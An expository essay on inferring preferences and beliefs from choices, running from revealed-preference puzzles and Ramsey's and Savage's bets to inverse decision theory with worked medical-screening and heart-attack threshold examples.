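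The attention model can mislead an observer who has described the options badly. Sen's guest takes an apple when there are two, but takes nothing if we remove the other one. The rule implies that she prefers the apple she took to an identical one, when she was only being polite. The offer of cocaine causes a different problem, because two explanations fit your decision to go home. The offer may have put you off the tea, or you may still prefer tea and have overlooked it once you heard about the cocaine. The second explanation is silly, but we can rule it out only because of what we know about people and cocaine.

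### How people interpret each other's choices

Psychologists have tested how people make these everyday inferences when they can see all the options. Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. For 43 of them, each card showed one or more bags of candy and which bag someone had taken. That bag always contained a particular candy, X. These students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The other 42 saw electric shocks instead of candy, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

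The researchers compared the rankings with a model that adds up the utilities of the items in each bag and assumes that people usually, but not always, take a bag with a higher total:

probability of taking bag j = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ))

The observer then uses Bayes' rule to estimate from a choice how much the person likes X. In a simplified example from the paper, each candy has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, so its average utility before any choice is 1.4.

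| Bag taken | Bags rejected | Average utility of X after seeing the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

The students' average rankings for candy closely matched the full model's, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They judged the strongest evidence to be someone taking X alone over a bag of four other candies. Taking X along with three other candies instead of a single candy was much weaker evidence, since almost anyone would do that. The students ranked cards with only one bag at the bottom.

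Jern and colleagues also tried ranking the choices by how likely each would be if X were the person's favourite. This gave a correlation of −0.51. A person offered only one bag is certain to take it whether they like X or hate it, so an observer also has to consider how likely the choice would be if the person had other tastes.

Taking one shock instead of four is weak evidence that the person finds that shock tolerable, because nearly everyone would do the same. The model's correlation with the average ranking was lower for shocks, at 0.90, and the students agreed less with one another. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report of the experiment, identified two groups, nine students in total, whose rankings fitted simple rules about one or two features of the choice better than they fitted the model.

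A second experiment addressed a puzzle from 1974. The psychologist Newtson had proposed that choosing X is stronger evidence of a taste for it when the person gets fewer other things with it and gives up more to have it. These two principles can conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A, and turns down one bag with B and C and another with D and E. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and turns down one bag with C and another with E. Lee gave up more, but Rachel got nothing besides X. Newtson's participants thought a choice like Rachel's was better evidence, and his principles could not explain why.

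Jern and colleagues repeated the comparison online, as one of eight with 20 participants each, and got the same result. Their model explains this result. Suppose again that every candy has a utility of 1 or 2, and that X has a utility of 2. Then nothing Rachel turned down can be better than what she took. But Lee's bag may total 3 while one of the others totals 4, so he is less likely to take his bag even if he loves X.

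In a third experiment, 30 people judged that making the same choice several times is stronger evidence of a preference than making it once. This judgment makes sense only if people sometimes fail to take what they like best, or have reasons the observer can't see. All the choosers in these experiments were imaginary, so the results show how observers reason, but not how often they are right about real people.

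The model also depends on what counts as a separate option. Suppose a commuter drives when she could have taken a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue one that is otherwise identical. If she keeps driving, the formula counts two rejected alternatives instead of one, so the observer infers a stronger preference for driving. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mistake. An observer can avoid it by using a formula that treats the buses as close substitutes, but must first know that commuters don't care about the colour.

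Young children also take the rejected options into account. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), preschoolers watched a puppet take five toys of the same type from a box in which that type made up 18, 50 or 100 per cent of the toys. The children then gave the puppet a toy. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports their average scores, out of 2, for giving it the type it had taken. The average was 0.96 when the box held only that type, 1.29 when half the toys were of that type, and 1.67 when 18 per cent were.

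Rarity matters because the puppet might have grabbed toys without looking. If one type made up 18 per cent of a large box, five toys grabbed blindly would all be of that type about once in 5,300 attempts, compared with once in 32 if it made up half. So five toys of a rare type are evidence that the puppet noticed the others and passed them over. Lucas and colleagues find that a simple econometric model of choice predicts the children's inferences.

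Toddlers between 18 and 24 months old made a similar distinction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. They watched an adult take five toys of one type from a box where that type made up either 18 or 82 per cent of the toys. The adult played happily with the toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the type was rare. If a type makes up 82 per cent of a large box, five toys picked at random will all be of that type more than a third of the time.

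## Can choices separate what an agent wants from what it believes?

At the end of Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, thinks she is dead and takes poison. She has only drunk a potion that makes her look dead, and he could have waited for her to wake and eloped with her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses this scene to argue that preferences are not simply choices, in a passage of his book that Decancq quotes in *Taking Preferences Seriously*. If they were, Romeo's choice would mean that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. An observer who knew what Romeo believed would infer only that he preferred death to life without Juliet.

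Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) replies that beliefs need to enter only the description of the options. Romeo thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, so those were his options. This keeps the link between preference and choice, but an observer still has to find out what Romeo believes before describing his options. The philosopher Francesco Guala imagines two friends, Tony and Vincent, who go to the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers another that he wrongly believes is closed. On Thoma's account, they chose from different sets of options, although an observer would see them do the same thing.

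The economist Decancq wonders how much this matters in practice, since beliefs are fixed in most applications. But the observer may still not know what those beliefs are. As with the closed box of fruit, a single choice can't separate tastes from beliefs, but a long series of well-chosen bets might.

### Measuring beliefs with bets

Frank Ramsey described such a series in his essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He starts by finding an event that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not. Suppose she prefers apples to cherries, and is indifferent between getting an apple on heads and a cherry on tails, and getting a cherry on heads and an apple on tails. If p is her probability of heads, then

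p·u(apple) + (1 − p)·u(cherry) = p·u(cherry) + (1 − p)·u(apple)

Since the two utilities differ, p must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* adds that the event must be ethically neutral, which roughly means that the agent doesn't care about the event for its own sake. If every prize were worth twice as much to her on heads, the same indifference would imply that p is 1/3.

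Ramsey then uses the coin to measure the gaps between her utilities, and her utilities to measure other probabilities. If she is indifferent between a banana for certain and a bet that pays an apple if it rains and a cherry if it doesn't, then

probability of rain = (u(banana) − u(cherry)) / (u(apple) − u(cherry))

With utilities of 10, 2 and 1 for apple, banana and cherry, her probability of rain is 1/9. This calculation requires the utility of an apple in the rain and of a cherry in dry weather. To measure these with the coin, the observer would have to offer her rain as part of a prize. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who could make such an offer because the subject believes he is all-powerful. An ordinary observer can offer her only the apple, and so has to assume that rain doesn't change its value to her. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* presents a new theorem that doesn't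 require ethically neutral events, but an observer who can't control the weather still faces this problem.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, built a theory around ordinary bets in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* (1990) explains that he distinguishes acts, consequences and states of nature. The agent chooses an act, and the state determines its consequence. If she would rather win a prize when it rains than win it when a coin lands heads, she must think rain more likely than heads. If she would also rather win it when at least one of two tosses lands heads than when it rains, her probability of rain must be between 1/2 and 3/4. Bets on longer runs of tosses narrow the range further.

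Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for every event. Her utilities are also unique apart from their zero point and unit. But he considers only utility functions that give each consequence the same utility in every state, and his axioms can't establish that her own utilities are the same in every state. The axioms do require her to rank prizes in the same order whether or not it rains, but she can do so even if every prize matters far more to her when it rains.

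### The same bets from different beliefs

Suppose Ruth thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, when she needs taxis. Dora thinks the probability of rain is 2/3 and values money equally whether or not it rains.

| Bet | Ruth's expected utility | Dora's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 euros if it rains | 10 | 6.67 |
| 15 euros if it stays dry | 7.5 | 5 |
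| 20 euros if it stays dry | 10 | 6.67 |
| 8 euros either way | 12 | 8 |

Dora's expected utility is always two thirds of Ruth's, so they rank every bet the same way. Both satisfy Savage's axioms, and his theorem assigns both a probability of 2/3, which is Dora's actual belief but not Ruth's.

The same trick works for any number of states. Take an agent with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(x, s), where s is the state and x the prize. Choose any positive factor k(s) for each state, and let K be the sum of k(s)·p(s) over all the states. Then define

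new probability of s = k(s)·p(s) / K

new utility of x in s = u(x, s) / k(s)

The factors cancel, so the new expected utility of every bet is the old one divided by K, and every choice stays the same. With factors of 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, K is 1.5 and Ruth's probabilities and utilities become Dora's.

Different assumptions about how much Ruth values money in wet and dry weather imply different beliefs about rain. Her bets also fit someone who is 99 per cent sure of rain and values money about 50 times as much on a dry day, or someone who gives rain a 1 per cent chance and values money 198 times as much on a wet day. Her bets are therefore consistent with any probability of rain strictly between zero and one. Even refusing a bet at any price is ambiguous. A man who won't pay anything for life insurance may be sure that he'll survive, or he may have nobody to leave the money to.

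The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to the man if she died, so he would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thought she had at most a 50% chance of surviving. Savage's method, which infers beliefs from choices between bets, would therefore overstate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

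One response is to redescribe the prize as "100 euros and my wife is alive", which might be worth the same in every state. But Savage's theory then requires the man to rank an act that yields this prize in every state, including the one in which his wife dies. Savage replied that he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. No observer could offer the man such an act, just as no observer could offer Maurice the choice that Dreier wanted to give him.

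### Which prize keeps its value?

An observer might instead look for a prize that is worth the same to the agent in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane found that the probabilities the observer infers depend on the prize chosen, and illustrated this with dollars and yen.

Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow. An agent is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 and one that pays a dollar if the rate is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to her at both rates, she must think the rates equally likely. But in yen, the first bet pays 100 and the second pays 150. If instead a yen is worth the same to her at both rates, and 150 yen are worth one and a half times as much as 100, she must give the first rate a probability of 0.6.

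The two assumptions can't both be true, because a dollar buys more yen in one state than in the other. Her preferences fit Savage's theory whichever currency the observer uses to describe them, so they can't show which assumption is true. If she lives in Osaka and never spends dollars, the second assumption is more plausible. But then the observer is using knowledge of her life to interpret her bets.

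### Watching her respond to news

The observer would learn no more by watching Ruth and Dora react to new evidence. Suppose they hear a forecast that is four times as likely on a wet day as on a dry one, and both update by Bayes' rule. Ruth's odds of rain go from 1:1 to 4:1, and Dora's from 2:1 to 8:1. Money is still worth twice as much to Ruth in the rain, so they keep making the same bets.

In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, Whitmeyer (2024) studies what an observer can learn from how an agent ranks sources of information. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and has only finitely many actions that are ever best. The observer doesn't need to know what the agent's actions are.

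Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, and takes an umbrella whenever that probability rises above 40 per cent. The observer offers her a detailed forecast that would move her probability to 0, 40 or 100 per cent. If she is indifferent between this forecast and one that combines the first two results, the same action must be best for her at every probability from 0 to 40 per cent. If she is also indifferent to combining the last two, one action must be best from 40 to 100 per cent. But if she prefers the detailed forecast to no forecast, no single action can be best over the whole range. Her best action must therefore change at exactly 40 per cent.

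Whitmeyer proves that a finite number of such comparisons can identify every action that is ever best for the agent and the beliefs at which it is best, though not what the action is called. The comparisons can't show how much is at stake for her, because doubling all her utilities would leave her rankings unchanged. A few measurements of how much more one source is worth to her than another would determine the scale of her utilities. Even then, the observer wouldn't learn how much she enjoys rain or sunshine for its own sake, because that doesn't depend on what she does.

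The rankings don't reveal her initial beliefs either. Whitmeyer shows that, for any starting probabilities that rule nothing out, some decision problem fits the same rankings. If the agent had started with a probability of rain of 2/3, the result that moved her from 50 to 40 per cent would have moved her from 67 to 57 per cent. So her rankings fit two people:

- one who starts at 50 per cent, takes an umbrella above 40 per cent, and minds getting wet 1.5 times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing
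- one who starts at 67 per cent, takes an umbrella above 57 per cent, and minds getting wet only 0.75 times as much

The second has twice the odds of rain and half the relative concern about it, just as Dora does compared with Ruth.

### When outcomes and states are not separate

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using mathematics by Ethan Bolker. In his theory, an agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions such as "it rains" or "it rains and I win 10 euros". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

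However, beliefs are not unique in this theory, even when the observer knows how the agent ranks every proposition. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero, and write P(A) for the probability of A and D(A) for its desirability. For a constant c, define

new probability of A = P(A)·(1 + c·D(A))

new desirability of A = D(A) / (1 + c·D(A))

If 1 + c·D(A) is positive for every proposition the agent thinks possible, the new probabilities and desirabilities give the same ranking as the old ones. For example, suppose dry weather and rain each have a probability of 1/2, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. With c = 1/2, dry weather has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3, while rain has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether the agent thinks dry weather is more likely than rain.

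Bolker's mathematics does give unique probabilities if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the agent, because any value of c other than zero would then make 1 + c·D(A) negative for some proposition. Instead of assuming this, James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), adds the agent's own judgments about which propositions are more likely. These judgments are evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from her preferences.

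### Evidence from outside ordinary bets

An observer who knows either an agent's beliefs or her utilities can often infer the other from her choices. Inverse decision theory, covered in the next section, starts from known probabilities. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) considers an analyst who knows the agent's initial beliefs and her utility from each action in each state, and wants to infer what she had learned before choosing.

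Suppose half of all days are wet, and she takes an umbrella on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. It rains on 80 per cent of the days when she takes it. If she has the same information every time she takes it, her probability of rain on those days must be 80 per cent. The analyst can check whether taking an umbrella is best for her at that probability, and Mensch adds a test of whether someone has been selecting her information to influence her. Both tests require knowing how much an umbrella is worth to her in each kind of weather, which her bets on the weather couldn't establish.

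The economist Edi Karni has proposed several ways to fill this gap. In a 1983 paper with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, he supplements the agent's actual preferences with those she would have if the states had given probabilities. An observer could ask Ruth and Dora to suppose that the chance of rain is 1/2, then offer each a choice between 10 euros if it rains and 15 if it doesn't. Ruth would bet on rain, because she values 10 euros on a wet day more than 15 on a dry one, while Dora would bet against it. The observer could then use the utilities inferred from these choices to interpret their real bets. This method assumes that people can set aside what they really believe, that doing so doesn't change what they want, and that they can correctly say what they would choose.

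*Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* uses a similar idea in a survey of parents in Rajasthan. Parents make hypothetical choices, and the questions vary in how much they tell them about what will happen. For example, parents' expectations about how good a match a daughter will make affect their answers only when the question doesn't specify it. The paper proves that such variation can identify both preferences and beliefs, and uses it to estimate how parents think a girl's education and age at marriage affect the quality of her match. The method assumes that parents answer hypothetical questions as they would really choose, and that their preferences stay the same whether or not a question specifies the outcome.

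Karni's *Foundations of Bayesian Theory* (2007) lets the agent influence how likely each state is. Suppose a homeowner thinks her cellar has a 1/2 chance of flooding, or 1/4 if she puts out sandbags. If we try to disguise her beliefs with factors of 2 for a flood and 1 for no flood, her expected utilities are divided by K, which is 1.5 without sandbags and 1.25 with them. They don't all shrink by the same proportion, so some of her choices between combinations of sandbags and bets would change. An observer who saw enough of these choices could work out her probabilities. The observer has to assume that sandbags change only the chance of a flood and perhaps take her some effort, without changing what money is worth to her in either state. The method doesn't work for events that people can't influence, such as rain.

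Manski's recommendation to ask people for their probabilities is more direct. He has applied it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Suppose the first player offers half of 10 euros. She may care about fairness, or she may care only about money and expect the other player to reject a smaller offer. If she cares only about money and is certain that he would accept 5 euros, she would rather offer 5 than 2 whenever she thinks the probability that he would accept 2 is below 5/8. Asking her for that probability could therefore rule out the selfish explanation.

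In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski reviews surveys that ask for the percentage chance of events such as losing a job, and concludes that people generally give informative answers. He argues that economists who refuse to ask make unsupported assumptions about what people expect. Relying on the answers also requires assuming that people have definite probabilities, report them honestly and use the same ones when they choose. Some people seem to answer "50 per cent" when they have no idea how likely the event is.

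Paying people for accuracy doesn't solve this if the value of money depends on the state. In a common method, people report a probability r of rain, then receive 1 − (1 − r)² euros if it rains and 1 − r² euros if it doesn't. With stakes this small, Dora does best by reporting her true probability of 2/3. But Ruth, who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, also does best by reporting 2/3, because she values money more when it rains. Asking her without payment would avoid this distortion but give her less reason to think carefully.

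## What does inverse decision theory recover, and when?

Inverse decision theory studies how to use an agent's decisions to infer how bad she thinks one mistake is compared with another. An observer can do this if they know how likely she thinks each outcome is. The field began in medicine, where researchers can often measure a test's accuracy but struggle to quantify the harm of a missed cancer or a needless operation.

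### From cervical screening to a general theory

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, credit the framework to Kalatu Davies, who wrote a 2005 doctoral thesis on it, and to Richard Swartz and his co-authors. Davies and Swartz worked together on screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. Standard screening starts with a Pap smear. If it is positive, a doctor examines the cervix under magnification (a colposcopy) and, if that is positive too, takes a biopsy. Only women with a positive biopsy get treatment.

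Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, took the accuracy of these tests from the literature and a sample of 624 women. They assumed that the standard procedure was the best one, then worked backwards to find which costs and losses would make it so. For example, they found that doctors should treat after a positive colposcopy without doing a biopsy if the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy. Anyone who thinks the biopsy is worth doing must therefore put that loss at 1.4 times the cost or more.

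One procedure gives only limits of this kind, so the losses are partially identified. To calculate the limits, the observer also needs to know how test results relate to the disease. In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, Davies, Cox and colleagues use data on each woman's disease state and the results of her Pap smear and colposcopy.

*Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) also compares the standard procedure with a proposed alternative and reports evidence in favour of the standard one. The inverse calculation alone can't provide such evidence, because it gives only the losses under which the procedure would be best. Someone still has to judge whether those losses are reasonable.

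Laidlaw and Russell study an observer who sees many separate decisions instead of one fixed procedure. They ask when such an observer can recover the agent's preferences exactly, and how many decisions this takes.

### One number from four losses

Their main example is an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Her observation is the patient's records and test results. The correct answer is to treat if the patient is having a heart attack and not to treat otherwise. The joint distribution describes how often each observation occurs together with each correct answer. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the observer both know this distribution, so both can calculate the probability q that a particular patient is having a heart attack.

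The doctor's preferences consist of four losses, one for each combination of decision and correct answer:

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| She does not treat | A | M (a miss) |
| She treats | N (needless treatment) | T |

Her expected loss is (1 − q)·N + q·T if she treats, and (1 − q)·A + q·M if she doesn't. Treating is at least as good when

q·(M − T) ≥ (1 − q)·(N − A)

which we can rearrange as q ≥ c, where

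c = (N − A) / ((N − A) + (M − T))

The number c, called the loss parameter, lies between 0 and 1 as long as the doctor prefers each correct decision to the corresponding mistake. She treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c, so a low c means she would rather treat needlessly than miss a heart attack.

Suppose Dr Ames assigns a loss of 9 to a missed heart attack, 1 to needless treatment, and 0 to either correct decision. Her c is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so she treats anyone with at least a 10 per cent risk. Dr Bell's losses are quite different, but she has the same c.

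| | Dr Ames | Dr Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly does not treat | 0 | 2 |
| Correctly treats | 0 | 5 |
| Treats needlessly | 1 | 4 |
| Misses a heart attack | 9 | 23 |
| c | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 | 2/(2 + 18) = 0.1 |

The two doctors treat exactly the same patients, so an observer can't tell which set of losses belongs to which doctor. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this is true of any two sets of losses with the same c. The observer learns only the ratio (1 − c)/c, which is 9 for both doctors. This is the extra loss from missing a heart attack rather than treating it, divided by the extra loss from treating a healthy patient rather than leaving them alone. If we read the cost-benefit ratio in the cervical study as the inverse of this, the net cost of needless treatment divided by the net benefit of needed treatment, then the lower limit of 0.0862 that Swartz and colleagues found corresponds to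 a c of about 0.08.

The observer doesn't learn how much is at stake for each doctor. For any patient, the difference between treating and not treating is twice as large for Dr Bell as for Dr Ames, which could affect other decisions. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent risk and a perfect test is available. Ordering it would delay other patients, which both doctors count as a loss of 1. The test would reduce Dr Ames's expected loss by 0.9 and Dr Bell's by 1.8, so only Dr Bell would order it. An observer who saw this decision, and knew how much each doctor minded the delay, could begin to tell them apart.

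### Why hard cases reveal more

Each decision puts a limit on c. If the doctor doesn't treat a patient with a 2 per cent risk, c must be above 0.02. If she treats a patient with a 60 per cent risk, c is at most 0.6. From these two decisions, we can infer only that she thinks a miss is somewhere between two thirds as bad as needless treatment and almost 49 times as bad. But if she doesn't treat a patient at 9 per cent and treats one at 11 per cent, the range narrows to about 8 to 10 times as bad.

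When the right answer is obvious, we learn nothing about c from the doctor's decisions. Any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and not one who certainly isn't. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a government deciding whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak of a dangerous disease. If a traveller has a negative result from a perfect test, any government would let him go. If he has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the government weighs public health against freedom of movement. Similarly, if a juror convicts after a confession and irrefutable evidence, we learn little about how bad she thinks it is to punish the innocent. If she refuses to convict on evidence that makes guilt 90 per cent likely, she must think a wrongful conviction is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

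Uncertainty made choices harder to interpret in the previous section, but it helps here because the observer knows what the agent believes. Each new probability works like a new menu because it offers the agent a different gamble between the two mistakes.

### How many decisions does the observer need?

The number depends on how often the doctor sees patients whose risk is close to c. Let ε be the largest error in c that the observer will accept, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. Let p_c be a number such that at least a share p_c·ε of patients have a risk within ε above c, and at least the same share have a risk within ε below it. It is roughly the density of patients around the threshold, and would be 1 if risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer needs no more than

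ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions, rounded up.

Suppose c is 0.1, and that 1 per cent of patients have a risk between 9 and 10 per cent and another 1 per cent between 10 and 11 per cent. Then 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with a probability of 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of patients were in each range, the formula would give 3,689 decisions.

If the record contains at least one patient from each of the two ranges, the doctor turned away the one below c and treated the one above it, so any value of c that fits her decisions is within 0.01 of the true one. The chance that 369 patients include nobody from a particular range is 0.99³⁶⁹, or about 2.5 per cent, so the chance of missing either range is at most 5 per cent.

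Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better in general. If the observer has fewer than ln(1/(2δ)) / (8·p_c·ε) decisions, every method will fail too often for some doctor and some mix of patients. In the example, this lower limit is 29 decisions. Both formulas are proportional to 1/(p_c·ε), so halving the acceptable error doubles the number of decisions if the density of patients stays the same.

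Now suppose it is certain whether each patient is having a heart attack. A doctor with a c of 0.4 and a doctor with a c of 0.6 would then make the same decision about every patient, so their decisions can't be used to tell them apart, however many patients they see. An estimate of c that is at most 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.1 for the second doctor, and an estimate above 0.5 is wrong by more than 0.1 for the first. Since any method for estimating c would get the same data from both doctors, it must be wrong by at least 0.1 at least half the time for at least one of them.

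Some uncertainty is not always enough to identify c precisely. If every patient had a risk below 2 per cent or above 60 per cent, few of the answers would be certain, but c could still be anywhere between the highest of the low risks and the lowest of the high ones. To narrow that range, the observer needs patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold. As Laidlaw and Russell point out, these are probably her hardest decisions, because the two options are almost equally good. Methods that choose questions that are easy to answer therefore have to give up some precision about her preferences.

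### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

So far the doctor has used all the evidence perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who chooses the best rule from a limited class. For example, a busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and make the best decisions she can with them.

Suppose a patient's full record, including a heart tracing, implies a 40 per cent risk, but patients with the same blood pressure and heart rate have an average risk of 5 per cent. A doctor with a c of 0.1 who ignores the tracing won't treat this patient. An observer who thinks the doctor read the tracing will wrongly conclude that her c is above 0.4, which would mean she considers a miss less than 1.5 times as bad as needless treatment. An observer who knows the doctor ignores the tracing will use the 5 per cent figure and conclude only that her c is above 0.05.

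When the observer knows the class of rules, recovering c is no harder than before. For each patient, the observer works out the value of c at which the best rule in the class would switch from treating that patient to not treating. For the doctor who reads only two numbers, this value is the risk given those two numbers. The observer uses these values in place of the full probabilities, and the same formula gives the number of decisions needed.

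This requires that, as c rises, the best rule in the class never starts treating additional patients, though it may stop treating some. Otherwise a decision to treat someone would not simply put an upper limit on c. Classes of rules that use only certain measurements satisfy this condition, and so do classes in which the doctor treats everyone above some cutoff on a fixed score.

The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, because different combinations of evidence and losses can produce the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell construct an example with two measurements that are always both positive or both negative. Given the first measurement alone, the risk of a positive answer is below 40 per cent when the measurement is negative and above 40 per cent when it is positive. Given the second alone, the dividing line is 60 per cent. Suppose one agent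 reads only the first measurement and has a c of 0.4, while another reads only the second and has a c of 0.6. Both treat exactly the patients whose measurements are positive, so an observer can't tell the agents apart, however many decisions it sees.

Laidlaw and Russell exclude such cases with a smoothness condition. It limits how quickly the disagreement between the agent's rule and the closest rule in each rival class can grow as c changes. The limit is proportional to the disagreement at the agent's actual c, so a rival class that can match her rule perfectly must also be able to match the best rules in her class for every other c. The example breaks this condition because, if the first agent's c changed slightly, her cutoff would move away from zero, and no cutoff on the second measurement would pick out the same patients.

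With this condition, the observer can recover both c and the agent's rule, but may need to see many more decisions. The number now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the acceptable error can require four times as many. It also grows with the variety of rules that the observer considers possible. If a doctor uses only a few entries from a long record, the number of decisions the theorem requires grows in proportion to the number of entries she uses, but only with the logarithm of the number available.

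These results assume that the observer knows something about the form of the agent's mistakes, because knowing only that they are small isn't enough. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a risk between 10 and 20 per cent, and losses are scaled so that a miss costs 0.9 and needless treatment 0.1. A doctor with a c of 0.1 who treats only patients whose risk is at least 20 per cent raises her average loss by at most 0.001 per patient. Her decisions are nearly the best possible for her, but they are identical to those of a perfect decision maker with a c of 0.2. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who assumes only that an agent's rule is close to optimal may never be able to recover c.

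### Does the doctor share the observer's probabilities?

Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that an observer rarely knows the true joint distribution and suggest estimating it from samples. Better estimates would make the observer's probabilities more accurate, but the doctor's probabilities may still differ from them.

Suppose Dr Cole has a c of 0.2 but overestimates risks, doubling any up to 50 per cent. She treats a patient whose true risk is 10 per cent, because she thinks his risk is 20 per cent, but not one whose true risk is 9 per cent, because she thinks it is 18 per cent. She also treats anyone whose true risk is above 50 per cent. Her decisions are the same as Dr Ames's, so an observer who assumes that her probabilities are correct will infer a c of 0.1 and conclude that she thinks a miss is nine times as bad as needless treatment, when she actually thinks it is four times as bad.

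Other values of c fit the same record. Dr Ames treats patients whose odds of a heart attack are 1:9 or higher. A doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad would treat at even odds or higher, but if she overestimates all odds by a factor of nine, she will treat the same patients as Dr Ames. If the observer allows for errors of any size, c could be anything between 0 and 1, just as Ruth's bets were consistent with any probability of rain. Asking the doctor how likely she thinks a heart attack is would help, provided that she can report the probabilities she acts on.

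Even a doctor with accurate probabilities may not minimise expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell mention prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people depart from expected utility. If a doctor knows that a risk is 10 per cent but gives it the weight that expected utility theory would give to a 20 per cent risk, she will behave like Dr Cole without being mistaken about any patient.

The same ambiguity affects a proposed test for discrimination. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. If a doctor treats insured patients once their risk reaches 10 per cent, but uninsured patients only once it reaches 20 per cent, she would appear to care less about missing a heart attack in someone without insurance. Comparing these thresholds is more informative than comparing how often she treats each group, since one group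 may contain more patients at high risk. But she would make the same choices if her c were 0.1 for everyone and she underestimated uninsured patients' risk by half. Uninsured patients would be undertreated in either case, but learning the correct risks would fix this only in the second.

### Choosing which cases to show

An observer who can choose the patients can pick one with the right risk instead of waiting for one. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) describes a game in which a machine selects cases and a human expert classifies them. Both do better the closer the machine's final estimate is to the expert's threshold. The machine starts with the probability of a positive answer in each case and a uniform prior over thresholds from 0 to 1.

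If the expert classifies each case by her true threshold, the machine can't do better on average than to show her a case in the middle of the remaining range.

| Risk of the patient shown | Her decision | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | treat | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | treat | 0 to 0.25 |
| 12.5% | treat | 0 to 0.125 |
| 6.25% | do not treat | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 9.375% | do not treat | 0.09375 to 0.125 |
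| 10.9375% | treat | 0.09375 to 0.109375 |

After six cases, the midpoint of the range is within 0.008 of her threshold, and each further case halves the range again. The observer who could only watch needed up to 369 patients for a 95 per cent chance of getting within 0.01.

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the machine can't rule out half the range after each answer, but it can make that half less probable. Suppose she answers correctly 80 per cent of the time and treats the patient at 50 per cent. The probability that c is at most 0.5 then rises from 50 to 80 per cent. As long as her accuracy exceeds 50 per cent by a fixed margin, the estimate still converges at a similar kind of rate.

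Robertson and colleagues extend the method to any expert whose chance of treating never falls as the true risk rises. They prove that such an expert behaves as if she drew a new threshold at random for each patient. A doctor who occasionally answers without looking acts as if her threshold were sometimes 0, treating everyone, and sometimes 1, treating almost nobody. A panel of three doctors with thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, who take cases at random, also behaves this way. The machine can show similar cases repeatedly and take a majority vote, which leads it to the median threshold of 0.1. This takes longer, because the votes split more evenly as cases approach the median.

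The machine can't distinguish a panel's answers from those of one doctor whose threshold varies in the same way. In a panel, a threshold of 0.1 is one member's preference and a compromise for the other two, while a single doctor may hold that preference only a third of the time.

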